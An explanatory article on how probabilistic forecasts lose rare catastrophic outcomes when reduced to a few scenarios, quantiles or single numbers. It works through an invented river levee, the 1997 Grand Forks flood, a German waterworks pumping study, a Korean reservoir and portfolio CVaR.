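# How summaries of uncertain forecasts lose rare catastrophic outcomes

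## Forecasts, scenarios and tails: what a summary keeps and what it drops

A probabilistic forecast lists the ways an uncertain quantity may turn out and gives each a probability. Weather services, central banks, epidemiologists and grid operators routinely produce such forecasts, often by running a model many times. The people who act on them usually see only a fraction of the output, such as a few scenarios, a band on a chart or a single number. This shortening is unavoidable and mostly harmless, but it becomes dangerous when it leaves out an unlikely disaster.

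In a hypothetical example, forecasters give a river a 60% chance of cresting at 5 m, a 39% chance of cresting at 7 m and a 1% chance of cresting at 9 m. A levee protects the town up to 8.5 m and fails above that, at a cost of 1 billion.

These crests and their probabilities form a predictive distribution, which is the set of all outcomes a model considers possible, each with its probability. Statisticians usually write it as a function F(z), the probability that the outcome is z or less; *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) uses this notation. For the river, F(5) is 0.60, F(7) is 0.99 and F(9) is 1. A scenario is one concrete outcome or course of events, such as a single crest, taken with its probability. The tail is the unlikely, extreme part of the distribution. Here it contains only the 9 m crest, which causes the worst losses. The town's expected loss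 is 1% of 1 billion, or 10 million, all from that crest.

Most forecasting models have no formula for their predictive distribution, so forecasters represent it with an ensemble, which is a large set of simulated outcomes. NOAA's *Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast System (HEFS)*, for example, forecasts American rivers with ensembles in which each member represents one possible outcome. A thousand simulations of the invented river would contain about 600 crests of 5 m, 390 of 7 m and 10 of 9 m.

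### Reasons to shorten a forecast, and ways to do it

Planners reduce the number of scenarios partly to save computing time. To find the best levee height or reservoir release, a planner has to work out the cost of each candidate decision under every scenario. *An Iterative Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework* (Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in power systems, where a calculation needs a great many scenarios to capture rare, heavy losses, but using that many makes it slow.

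People also have limited attention. According to Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, adding a range to a single best forecast triples the cognitive load. Raftery also suggests that officials may prefer a single number because they can more easily blame the forecaster when things go wrong.

The shortest summary is a single number. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) treats any such number as one chosen feature of the predictive distribution, and argues that whoever asks for it should state which feature they want or how they will score the answer. The choice matters for the river, where the mean crest is 5.82 m, a height the forecast gives no chance of occurring. Averaging also mutes extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, make this point about AI weather models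 trained to minimise squared error. The output of these models estimates the mean, so a flattened heatwave follows from the training target and does not necessarily indicate a bad model.

A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. The river's 5% quantile and its median (the 50% quantile) are both 5 m, and its 95% quantile is 7 m, so a band between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from 5 m to 7 m. Extending the band to the 99% quantile doesn't change it, because exactly 99% of the probability lies at 7 m or below. The outermost shading on real river charts typically stops before the 99% quantile. The National Weather Service's *Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service (HEFS)* fact sheet says that about 5% of the simulated levels lie above the shading.

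A single quantile can still be the right summary if it is chosen to guard against the more dangerous error. Raftery recounts how the International Whaling Commission set quotas for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales. The safe catch was uncertain and overestimating it was the danger, so the commission's scientists took the 5% quantile as their limit. Policy-makers then argued about that number and largely ignored the rest of the distribution. Using it took them no more effort than using a best guess would have, and the whale stock grew over the following ten years.

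A summary can also reduce a forecast to the probability of one event. An exceedance probability is the probability that a quantity passes a stated threshold; for the river and 8.5 m, it is 1%. This gives the chance of a disaster but not its size. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for size by averaging the loss over a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Arpón, Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli define it in *Scenario Reduction for Risk-Averse Stochastic Programs*, alongside value at risk, which is a quantile of the loss. The two can differ greatly. The 95% and 99% quantiles of the town's loss are both zero, but the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 200 million, since one in five of those cases costs 1 billion.

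The remaining option is a short list of weighted scenarios. Its advantage is that people can picture the outcomes and software can compute with them.

### Three places where a tail can vanish

Town officials may not learn about the 9 m crest because the model never produced it, the summary dropped it, or the reader overlooked it. The remedy depends on which of these happened, and a better chart won't help if the flood was never simulated.

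Suppose the river forecast rests on 50 simulations. Each has a 1% chance of producing 9 m, so the chance that none does is 0.99 to the power 50, about 61%. If exactly one does, the estimated risk is 2%, twice the true figure. The estimate cannot be 1%, because an ensemble of M members can express probabilities only in steps of 1/M, as *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) points out. With four members, the steps are 25%.

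More simulations help an ensemble cover rare extremes. Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, compared a 50-member ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF with 7,424 simulations from an AI model. The small ensemble failed to cover 5.8% of that summer's heat extremes over land, while the huge one failed to cover 0.6%. An ensemble can also miss extremes because its range is too narrow. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble. For WeatherNext2, an AI model, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction lowered the ECMWF figure to 9–16% without adding simulations, but it overshot, and records then occurred only about 72% as often as the corrected forecasts implied.

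Model uncertainty can mean the uncertainty in a model's output, which these ensembles contain. The term also covers doubt about whether the model itself is right, and running the same model more times doesn't reduce that doubt. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) states that the probability in any risk estimate holds only if the main argument behind it is correct. Suppose the town gives its river model a 10% chance of being wrong, and guesses that a 9 m crest would have a 10% probability in that case. The risk of that crest is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%, nearly double the forecast's 1%.

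Even when the model does produce the tail, a sensible-looking cut-off can remove it. Raftery's team ran Probcast, a public weather website for the Pacific Northwest that showed the probability of events such as freezing temperatures and very heavy rain. The site left the field blank for any probability below 5%, so it would not have shown the river's 1%. Storing fewer simulations has a similar effect, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to forecasting software, warns that the loss of precision is usually greatest in the tails.

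Readers may overlook a small probability even when it is clearly stated. Insurance researchers use the term "threshold level of concern" for the probability below which a person treats a risk as zero. In *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, Robinson and Botzen (2018) asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners what they would pay to insure against €60,000 of flood damage, at probabilities rising from 0.01% to 95%. At 1%, only 90 would pay nothing, and 59 of those refused at every probability. So most people do respond to a 1% risk when they are shown the probability and the loss together. However, this was an online exercise with nothing else competing for attention, and nearly half of the 982 respondents in the analysis gave at least one inconsistent answer. Organisations have more to distract them. According to a review by McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), *High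 impact low probability events*, they may acknowledge an extreme event but still spend their money on preparing for milder scenarios that they think are more likely.

### Grand Forks, 1997 and 2026

These failures can overlap in a real flood. Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, face each other across the Red River. On 27 February 1997 the US National Weather Service published an outlook that put the spring crest there at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The agency ran no scenario for above-average precipitation, according to *Forecasting Methodology*, part of its own review of the disaster. In early April a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation. Levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53.0 feet, the river crested at 54.35 feet, and damage in and around the two towns came to about $3.6 billion, according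 to the agency's *Executive Summary*.

Nobody had simulated a wet scenario, so there was none for a summary to drop. Even if forecasters had simulated one, the river height they predicted for it would probably still have been too low, because they converted flow to height using a curve fitted to earlier floods and extended past the highest flow on record. The agency's later analysis explained a gap of about 3.8 feet between the forecast and actual levels. It attributed 2.0 feet of the gap to effects of the river's very mild slope and 0.8 feet to bridges, neither of which the curve captured.

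The higher of the two figures was roughly a median, since the river had equalled or passed it in 6 of 12 outlooks between 1980 and 1997. But interviewers for the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* review learned that many users had also mistaken the two figures for a minimum and a maximum. Forecasters kept repeating 49 feet for a week after the blizzard. People found that number reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above a record flood that the city had survived in 1979.

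The National Weather Service now runs its model through the weather of 70 past years and ranks the resulting crests. Its *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2026), issued on 12 March, gave Grand Forks an even chance of passing 32.8 feet and a 5% chance of passing 47.4 feet. This is far more informative than the two figures from 1997, but the table stops at 5%, which leaves out about three of the 70 simulated crests. The outlook includes a warning that the river may rise higher, but readers cannot tell from the table whether those three crests are 48 feet or 55.

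### How the 9 m crest drops off a short list

In the invented example, the model's forecast includes the 9 m crest, with a probability of 1%. A planner now asks for two scenarios instead of three. Replacing a large ensemble with a few weighted scenarios is called scenario reduction. A common rule, for which several search algorithms exist, is to change the distribution as little as possible. The change from dropping an outcome equals its probability times its distance to the nearest remaining outcome, and its probability is then added to that outcome's.

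| Crest dropped | Probability | Distance to nearest kept crest | Cost of dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.60 | 2 m | 1.20 |
| 7 m | 0.39 | 2 m | 0.78 |
| 9 m | 0.01 | 2 m | 0.02 |

Removing the 9 m crest changes the forecast far less than removing either of the other two. The remaining scenarios are a 5 m crest at 60% and a 7 m crest at 40%. They describe the river very well, and the mean crest moves by only 2 cm. But neither crest overtops the levee, so the expected loss falls from 10 million to zero, and the CVaR falls with it.

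In the middle row of the table, the 7 m crest is equally far from the 5 m and 9 m crests, so the rule allows its 39% probability to go to either one. The probability moved times the distance is 0.78 in both cases. The expected loss stays at 10 million if the probability goes to the 5 m crest, but rises to 400 million if it goes to the 9 m crest.

Clustering groups similar outcomes and represents each group by one member or by the group's average. With two groups, 7 m and 9 m end up together. If the more likely member, 7 m, represents them, the result is the same as above. If the average does, the upper scenario becomes (0.39 × 7 + 0.01 × 9) / 0.40, or 7.05 m, so the disastrous 9 m outcome raises it by only 5 cm.

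Moment matching instead looks for a few scenarios that reproduce the mean, the variance and perhaps higher moments of the full distribution. *Scenario (tree) generation methods*, a set of online course notes, describes it as minimising the squared gaps between the moments of the short list and their targets. The river forecast has a mean of 5.82 m and a variance of 1.05 m². Two equally likely scenarios with those values lie one standard deviation either side of the mean, near 4.8 m and 6.8 m. Matching the skewness too, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, requires unequal weights and gives about 5.05 m at 64% and 7.19 m at 36%. The levee still holds in both scenarios, even though they match all three moments.

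These methods all fail in the same way because they measure closeness in metres, while the town's harm is in money. If damage rose by only 1 million for each metre of water, moving 1% of the probability by 2 m would shift the expected loss by 20,000, a negligible amount. Between 7 m and 9 m, however, damage rises by 500 million per metre. The usual error guarantee for scenario reduction multiplies the distance in the table by this steepest rate. Here that is 0.02 m times 500 million per metre, or 10 million, which is the entire expected loss, so the guarantee is correct but of no use to the town. Zhuang and colleagues note that, in power systems generally, statistically similar scenarios need not call for similar decisions. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (2015) cautions that adding scenarios may not be a practical remedy, since methods that fit the distribution as a whole may need a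 prohibitive number to represent the tail adequately.

The dropping rule can keep a rare outcome if it lies far enough from its neighbour. It keeps a 1% crest in preference to the 7 m crest when 0.01 times the rare crest's distance from its neighbour exceeds 0.78, the equivalent figure for the 7 m crest. That requires a distance of more than 78 m. No river has crests that far apart, but other quantities have tails that extend much further relative to their usual range.

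Measuring the distance between scenarios in money instead of metres reverses the result. The 5 m and 7 m crests cause the town no damage, so merging them introduces no error, while the 9 m crest costs 10 million and has to be kept. The two scenarios are then "no damage" at 99% and "levee fails" at 1%, and the expected loss is exact. However, the planner must know the height of the levee and the cost of its failure before shortening the forecast. The resulting list is also useful only for estimating the town's loss. A ferry operator who has to stop sailing at 6 m, for example, needs the 5 m and 7 m crests kept separate.

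## Five scenarios for a German waterworks

A drinking-water supplier can save money by filling its tank when electricity is cheap, but it has to plan the pumping before it knows how much water people will use or what electricity will cost. In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) forecast demand and prices for a German supplier, then cut the forecast from 1,000 scenarios to five so that the scheduling software could handle it. Kley-Holsteg also checked how well the five scenarios represented the tails of the full forecast.

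### The pumping problem

The supplier in the study buys electricity in a day-ahead auction, where bids for each hour of the next day are due at noon. If the pumps use more or less electricity than the supplier bought, it settles the difference at an imbalance price that becomes known only afterwards. A schedule covers 36 hours and depends on three uncertain quantities: water demand, the day-ahead price and the imbalance price. Each pump is either off or running at a fixed speed. Kley-Holsteg simplified the real network to pumps, one tank of 44,000 m³ and one supply area, and narrowed several hundred possible pump combinations to nine.

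The study used hourly data from 2021 to 2025 and kept the last year for testing. Models fitted to the earlier years generate 1,000 trajectories, each giving demand and both prices hour by hour. Demand varies independently of the prices in these simulations because errors in forecasting demand showed little connection to errors in forecasting prices, even at the extremes.

The software searches for the schedule that minimises this sum:

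(1 − λ) × expected electricity cost + λ × CVaR of electricity cost + pump start-up costs + reliability penalties

The number λ sets the weight given to bad outcomes, and the main tests used 0.5. CVaR here covers the worst 20% of cases. The reliability penalties grow as the tank level or the pumping height leaves its normal range. Beyond a critical limit, they outweigh almost every other consideration, so the software avoids going there.

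If the five scenarios were equally likely, the worst 20% of cases would be exactly one scenario, and the CVaR term would depend entirely on which trajectory was used for it. The actual weights are unequal, but the term still depends on very few trajectories.

Kley-Holsteg picked 100 starting points at random from 2025 and repeated each run three times, then tested each schedule against the demand and prices that actually occurred.

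### Choosing which scenarios to keep

Scenario reduction needs a measure of how far a short list departs from the full forecast. The most common one is the Wasserstein distance, which treats probability as a load to be transported. Suppose the full forecast gives scenario i the probability p_i, the short list gives scenario j the probability q_j, and π_ij is the amount moved from i to j. As Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, define it, the basic version of the distance is the smallest possible value of

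Σ π_ij × (distance between scenarios i and j)

when exactly p_i leaves each original scenario and exactly q_j arrives at each scenario on the list. The rule that dropped the 9 m river crest was a simple case of this. For trajectories, the distance between two scenarios usually combines the differences in every hour: square them, add them up and take the square root. Kley-Holsteg first put demand and prices on a common scale, since cubic metres and euros are not comparable.

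The standard reduction method comes from *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003). They proved that once the planner has chosen which scenarios to keep, the best weights come from the rule in the river example, which passes each dropped scenario's probability to the nearest kept one. These weights minimize the Wasserstein distance between the full set and the reduced one. To calculate that distance, the planner multiplies each dropped scenario's probability by its distance to the nearest kept scenario and adds up the results.

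Deciding which scenarios to keep is much harder. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five scenarios out of 1,000, so Dupačová and colleagues proposed two shortcuts. Backward reduction starts with the full set and repeatedly deletes the scenario whose removal least increases the distance between the reduced set and the full one. Forward selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the scenario that most reduces that distance.

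An invented forecast of one day's water demand shows how both shortcuts treat a rare extreme. Demand is 60,000 m³ with a probability of 24%, and 61,000, 63,000 or 64,000 m³ with a probability of 25% each. There is also a 1% chance of a heatwave that pushes demand to 80,000 m³. Forward selection builds its list in this order:

| Step | Demand added (thousand m³) | Wasserstein distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
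| 1 | 63 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 61 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 |

The heatwave comes last. Backward reduction deletes it first because its probability times its distance to the nearest scenario is 0.01 × 16 = 0.16, and the next smallest product is 0.24 × 1 = 0.24. A list of four would omit the heatwave under either method, although the other four demands lie within 4,000 m³ of one another.

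Dupačová and colleagues tested their algorithms on 729 equally likely courses of electricity demand over a week. Removing half of the scenarios reduced accuracy by about 10%, and keeping only ten preserved roughly half the accuracy. These percentages compare Wasserstein distances, with the best single scenario counted as zero accuracy, so they don't measure the effect on generating costs. Forward selection chose slightly better small sets. It took 19 seconds to find ten scenarios but more than two hours to find 600, whereas backward reduction took 8 seconds for any number. The algorithms were already available to users in SCENRED, a program added to the optimisation package GAMS in May 2002, according to Gröwe-Kuska, Heitsch and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction and scenario tree construction for power management problems*.

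Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues point out that reducing scenarios by minimising the Wasserstein distance, with every kept scenario taken from the original set, is the same task as k-medians clustering, which looks for k centres that minimise the total distance from each point to its nearest centre. If the measure squares the distances and allows new scenarios, the task becomes k-means clustering, in which each centre is the average of its group. No known algorithm solves large cases of either problem both exactly and quickly. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues also show that there is no fixed limit on how much worse the popular greedy shortcut's list can be than the best one, and they propose alternatives that have such a limit.

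Squaring the distances favors keeping an outlier. In the water example, the penalty for deleting the heatwave is now 0.01 × 16², or 2.56, about ten times the penalty for deleting the 60,000 m³ scenario. With only two groups, k-means puts the heatwave in one and the four ordinary demands in the other.

### The energy distance

Kley-Holsteg's main method used a different measure, which Ziel (2020), in *The energy distance for ensemble and scenario reduction*, had proposed for this purpose. Let X be a random draw from the short list, Y a random draw from the full forecast, and X′ and Y′ second, independent draws from each. Up to a constant factor, the energy distance is

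2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where E means the average over all draws. The first term measures how far the list lies from the forecast. The other two account for the spread within each, so a list that sits in the right place but bunches too tightly scores badly. The distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Finding the weights takes more computation than under the Wasserstein rule, but the probability of a dropped scenario no longer has to go to a single neighbour.

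Ziel illustrates the benefit with four equally likely trajectories, three rising and one falling. Three of the four zigzag with peaks at even time steps, but one of the rising trajectories peaks at odd steps. When reducing the four to two, the Wasserstein method keeps the trajectory with odd-step peaks, because it is the most central of the rising group, and gives it a weight of 75%. The average of the two scenarios then peaks at the wrong times. The energy distance keeps a more typical rising trajectory and preserves the timing. For a waterworks, the Wasserstein choice could put the forecast demand peak in the wrong hours.

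This gain does not extend to rare extremes. For a single quantity, the Wasserstein distance adds up the gaps between the two cumulative distribution functions, while the energy distance adds up the squares of those gaps. In the water example, dropping the heatwave leaves a gap of 0.01 over 16 units, and dropping the 60,000 m³ scenario leaves a gap of 0.24 over one unit. The Wasserstein distances are 0.16 and 0.24, so losing the heatwave counts two-thirds as much as losing the 60,000 m³ scenario. With squared gaps, the figures are 0.0016 and 0.0576, so it counts one thirty-sixth as much.

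### Why a small distance was supposed to be enough

The Wasserstein distance is popular largely because Dupačová and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a short list close to the full forecast leads to nearly the same optimal cost. As in the river example, if the cost of any schedule changes by at most L euros when the scenario changes by one unit, the reduction changes the schedule's expected cost, and therefore the optimal cost, by at most L × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance.

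This limit applies to every schedule, so it also applies to the cost of the cheapest one. The schedule chosen using the short list may still not be the best, but its expected cost exceeds the best schedule's by at most 2 × L × W, because the list may understate the cost of the chosen schedule by up to L × W and overstate the cost of the best one by the same amount.

The limit on the error is looser for planners who care about CVaR, the average over the worst cases, and it loosens further as they focus on rarer disasters. Averaging over only the worst 20% of cases multiplies the possible error by five, and averaging over the worst 1% multiplies it by 100.

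The bound fails completely if costs jump. Suppose the supplier pays €100,000 whenever demand exceeds 70,000 m³. Demands of 69,900 and 70,100 m³ then differ in cost by €100,000, and so would demands one litre either side of the limit. No finite L covers this case, so even a tiny Wasserstein distance does not limit the error.

Such jumps are common in practice. A little extra demand may force an operator to start another pump, and in Kley-Holsteg's tests an emergency schedule takes over for the rest of the run after the first breach of a critical limit. Dupačová and colleagues studied a power system that also had units to switch on and off, and they justified their choice of distance by treating those switching decisions as already fixed.

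*Scenario reduction in stochastic programming with respect to discrepancy distances* (Henrion, Küchler and Römisch, 2007) recommends comparing the probabilities of events for problems with jumps. Its measure is the largest difference between an event's probability in the full forecast and its probability in the short list. For the event "demand exceeds 70,000 m³", a difference of one percentage point changes the expected penalty by €1,000.

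This protection requires long lists of scenarios. The strictest form of the measure, which covers practically every event, equals the total probability of the dropped scenarios. With equally likely scenarios, a tolerance of 10% means keeping 90% of them, and a cut from 1,000 to five leaves an error of 99.5%. Narrower classes of events allow shorter lists, but then finding the best list exactly is impossible at realistic sizes. A tolerance of 10% would still permit the loss of any disaster with a probability below 10%.

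*Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Aigner, Denzler and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer guarantee, but it assumes that costs rise with the scenario's values and that a 10% increase in demand, for example, can multiply the cost by at most a fixed factor. A penalty that is zero below a threshold breaks this assumption, because a rise from zero to €100,000 exceeds any fixed factor.

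*Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (2026) obtains guarantees for problems with on/off decisions by measuring how far apart scenarios are in their effect on the decision, which is related to selecting scenarios by their losses. Some methods of this kind solve many small optimisation problems just to compare the scenarios, which may be impractical for large systems, according to *Scenario Reduction for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (2026).

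### What happened to the tails

Kley-Holsteg compared lists chosen by the energy distance, by the Wasserstein distance and by random sampling. One test measured how closely each list reproduced the tail quantiles of the 1,000 trajectories, and another measured how well it predicted the tails of what happened in 2025. Methods that approximated the whole distribution better did not reliably preserve its tails, where random sampling was surprisingly competitive.

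For one of the study's water-demand models, cutting the forecast to five scenarios raised the average error of the central forecast by less than 3%, but it worsened the score for extreme quantiles by 29% in one tail and 19% in the other. This score penalises a quantile for lying too far from the observed value. Some of the loss in the tails is unavoidable, because in a list of five equally likely scenarios, every quantile below 20% equals the lowest scenario.

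"Tail" here means the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of quantiles, or only the highest 20% for day-ahead prices. This matches the study's CVaR, but outcomes that occur one day in five are far more common than rare catastrophes.

The definition also helps to explain why random sampling did well. If the trajectories are ranked by total demand, five random draws have a 67% chance of including at least one from the top 20%, but only about a 5% chance of including one from the top 1%. Each trajectory is equally likely to be drawn, so random samples represent every part of the distribution in the right proportion on average, but a single short list will usually contain no rare disaster.

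Kley-Holsteg then varied the list and measured the effect on the schedules. All versions below use the same forecasting model, and the costs are for one day of pumping.

| Input to the scheduling software | Average cost (€) | Average hour of first reliability violation | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 6,110 | 20.9 | 331 |
| Five scenarios | 6,102 | 29.0 | 316 |
| Five scenarios chosen from transformed data | 6,091 | 29.1 | 307 |
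| Ten scenarios | 6,089 | 30.4 | 599 |

Using five scenarios instead of one forecast barely changed the cost, but it delayed the first violation by about eight hours and roughly halved the share of electricity that the supplier had to settle at the imbalance price. The software solved the single-forecast version in one piece and the others in overlapping 12-hour windows, so the number of scenarios may not explain the whole difference.

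Using ten scenarios instead of five saved another €14 a day, or 0.2%, but nearly doubled the running time. With perfect knowledge of demand and prices, the daily cost would have been €5,791, so the extra scenarios closed only about 4% of the remaining gap.

The transformation compresses very large values, such as price spikes, before the software measures distances. It made the Wasserstein method about as good as the energy distance, which had been less sensitive to how the data were prepared. The transformed version in the table also uses a variant of the energy distance that gives less weight to large differences. Both changes reduce the influence of extreme values, so the transformed version's small saving is not evidence that the list represented disasters better.

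Changing the attitude to risk made even less difference. The average cost changed by less than €1 when Kley-Holsteg replaced an objective based only on expected electricity cost with one based only on CVaR. Kley-Holsteg suggests several reasons, including the tight reliability rules, the difficulty of predicting imbalance prices and the weak representation of tails in the short list, which matters because a CVaR objective can account only for the scenarios on that list.

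These results do not show how the schedules would fare in a disaster. An event with a 1% chance in any one run has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100, and repeating the same dates adds no new events. The price models also left out the extreme prices of the 2022 energy crisis, to avoid distorting the estimates for normal times. That is reasonable for routine scheduling, but it means the 1,000 trajectories may underrepresent another such crisis even before scenario reduction.

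The method worked well for ordinary operation. The study's best schedule would save an estimated €236,000 a year, or roughly 9%, compared with pumping that ignores price changes. Kley-Holsteg concludes that when the objective is sensitive to tails, scenario reduction should give more weight to the part of the tail that affects the decision.

### A reservoir where more of the extremes survived

*Comparison of scenario reduction approaches for reservoir inflow timeseries* (Koo, Abraham and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft, tested scenario reduction on floods. The researchers trained a neural network to forecast the flow into South Korea's Daecheong reservoir. Every hour it produced 1,000 equally likely scenarios for the next 12 hours. The researchers picked six moments from two floods in 2011 and 2012, when inflow was rising, falling or steady, and reduced the 1,000 scenarios for each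 moment to between 10 and 50.

They compared four distances. They used forward selection with the Wasserstein and energy distances, and k-means clustering with the Euclidean distance. With the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences hour by hour, they used k-medians clustering. To keep the scenarios realistic, they replaced each cluster's centre with the nearest original scenario.

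The energy distance best preserved the mean and the links between inflows at different hours, and it was among the best at preserving the standard deviation. To assess the extremes, the researchers measured the gap between the largest and smallest total inflow on each list. The Manhattan and Euclidean lists kept a wider range than the other two. In one case with ten scenarios, their range was about 2,500 in the study's units, compared with less than 1,500 for the others.

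By this measure, random sampling would probably have done badly. Ten random draws from 1,000 have a 1% chance of including the largest inflow. A method can therefore score well on the outer 20% of quantiles and still miss the worst case almost every time.

Koo and colleagues explain their result by saying that the Wasserstein distance gives little weight to rare scenarios, while clustering depends only on how far apart scenarios are. This explanation is unconvincing because each of the 1,000 scenarios had the same probability and so counted equally under both approaches. Minimising the Wasserstein distance is also a k-medians clustering problem, as Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues note.

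The search algorithms may matter more. Forward selection starts with the most central scenario and keeps every scenario it selects, whereas clustering adjusts all its groups together. Squaring the distances should also help k-means keep outliers. Koo and colleagues argue that no single algorithm suits all four distances, but because they used different algorithms, we can't tell whether the distance or the algorithm preserved the extremes.

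The researchers recommend keeping about 30 scenarios and using the Manhattan or Euclidean distance. Either took about four or five seconds for a list of that length, while the energy distance took 12 minutes, which is too slow for decisions during a flood. They did not test whether the wider range would lead to better reservoir releases. The range also depends on only two scenarios per list, and one of those is the lowest inflow, which poses no flood risk.

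The neural network's forecast ranges were too narrow. Its 95% intervals contained the actual hourly inflow only about 39% of the time, and the full range of the 1,000 scenarios contained it only 64% of the time. Koo and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of large floods in the training data. In the 2012 flood, inflow peaked at 3,093 m³ per second, slightly above the highest value in any scenario, so the peak would have been missed even if all 1,000 had been kept.

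## Portfolio selection: choosing scenarios by the losses they cause

Scenario reduction at the waterworks compared curves of demand and price without accounting for what each one would cost the supplier. The opposite approach, choosing scenarios by the losses they cause, is most developed in portfolio selection.

An investor divides money among assets before knowing their returns. If x_i is the share of the money in asset i and Y_i is that asset's return, the portfolio's loss is −Σ x_i Y_i. In a common version of the problem, the investor minimizes CVaR while reaching a target expected return, without short-selling (betting on a fall in price).

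CVaR improves on two older measures of risk. Variance treats large gains as risk, as well as large losses. Value at risk (VaR), a quantile of the loss, can make splitting money between investments look riskier than keeping it in one. Suppose two loans each have an independent 4% chance of default, and a default wipes out the money lent. With 100 in a single loan, the 95% VaR is zero, because the chance of default is below 5%. Splitting the money evenly leaves a 7.84% chance of losing at least 50, so the VaR rises to 50. The CVaR over the worst 5% of cases instead falls from 80 to 51.6.

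To calculate CVaR from a list of scenarios, software finds the number η that minimises

η + E[max(loss − η, 0)] / (1 − β)

where β is the tail level, such as 0.99. The minimum is the CVaR, and the VaR is one value of η that attains it. Arpón and colleagues point out that a scenario whose loss is below η adds nothing to the average, so generating it could be considered a waste. Out of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, the 99% CVaR depends on the worst ten. Out of 100, it depends on one.

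### Matching four moments

Moment matching does not single out those scenarios. In 2001 Høyland and Wallace published a version of the method for investment planning over several periods. *Comment on ‘generating scenario trees for multistage decision problems’* (2002) says they found its scenarios by solving a nonlinear optimisation problem.

Høyland, Kaut and Wallace (2003), in *A Heuristic for Moment-Matching Scenario Generation*, generate scenarios that match the correlations between assets and the first four moments of each asset's return: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. The algorithm starts with random draws from a normal distribution. It transforms each asset's draws to correct their moments, then mixes the draws across assets, using a Cholesky decomposition, to correct their correlations. It repeats these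 steps until the moments and correlations are close enough to their targets. Generating 1,000 scenarios for 20 variables took 48 seconds on a Pentium III computer.

Twenty assets have 80 moments and 190 correlations, or 270 targets. A list of 1,000 scenarios contains 20,000 returns, so many different lists can meet the same targets, and their tails can differ widely.

Two invented forecasts of a monthly return show how widely. Both have a mean of zero, a standard deviation of 5%, no skewness and a kurtosis of 6:

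| Forecast | Possible returns | 99% CVaR | 99.9% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±12.2% (8.3% each), otherwise 0 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| B | ±40% (0.05% each), ±7.1% (23% each), otherwise 0 | 8.8% | 23.6% |

An investor who looks at the 99% CVaR would think B safer, although only B contains a 40% crash. The kurtosis limits the probability of a move of eight standard deviations or more to 6/8⁴, about 0.15%. But a portfolio that never crashes and one that crashes every few decades are both within that limit.

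Correlations have a similar weakness, because two pairs of assets can have the same correlation while only one pair tends to crash together. *A copula-based heuristic for scenario generation* (2011) replaces correlations with copulas, functions that describe how variables move together, separately from how each one behaves alone. In *Evaluation of scenario-generation methods for stochastic programming*, Kaut and Wallace (2007) argue that a method should be judged by how well it suits the particular decision model. By that standard, scenarios that match four moments may be adequate for an investor who cares about variance but not for one who cares about CVaR.

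### The risk region

Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace found a way to identify the scenarios that matter before anyone has chosen a portfolio. They set out the theory in *Problem-driven scenario generation* and applied it to harder cases in *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures* (2018). Their central concept is the risk region, which contains every outcome that falls in the tail of the loss for at least one permitted portfolio. An outcome y belongs to the region if there is a permitted portfolio x for which

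loss(x, y) ≥ q(x)

where q(x) is the β-quantile of that portfolio's own loss.

An outcome outside the region is never among the worst cases, whatever the investor buys. Its exact value has no effect on the CVaR, so the software can replace it with any other outcome outside the region. The proof covers every risk measure that depends only on the tail, so it would also hold for an average of the squares of the worst losses. When returns vary continuously, the theorem requires a further condition to ensure that merging outcomes doesn't lower the quantile. This condition normally holds if the investor can choose between at least two genuinely different portfolios.

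The usual replacement for the outcomes outside the region is their average. In portfolio selection, this average is also outside the region, because an average of outcomes that are harmless to every portfolio is also harmless. Averaging preserves each portfolio's expected return, so the same portfolios meet the investor's target.

Suppose an investor can divide money between an airline and an oil producer, and a model has produced 100 equally likely months:

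| Kind of month | Number of months | Airline | Oil producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline does better | 40 | +3% | +1% |
| Oil producer does better | 40 | +1% | +3% |
| Both slip | 17 | −2% | −2% |
| Airline crashes | 1 | −30% | +2% |
| Oil producer crashes | 1 | +2% | −30% |
| Both crash | 1 | −16% | −16% |

The investor wants a low 99% CVaR, which here is the loss in the worst month. The 99% quantile is the second-largest loss, so the risk region contains every month that ranks among the two worst for some mix of the stocks. The two worst months are crashes for every mix. The 97 months without a crash can therefore be merged into one scenario with a return of 1.3% for each stock and a probability of 97%.

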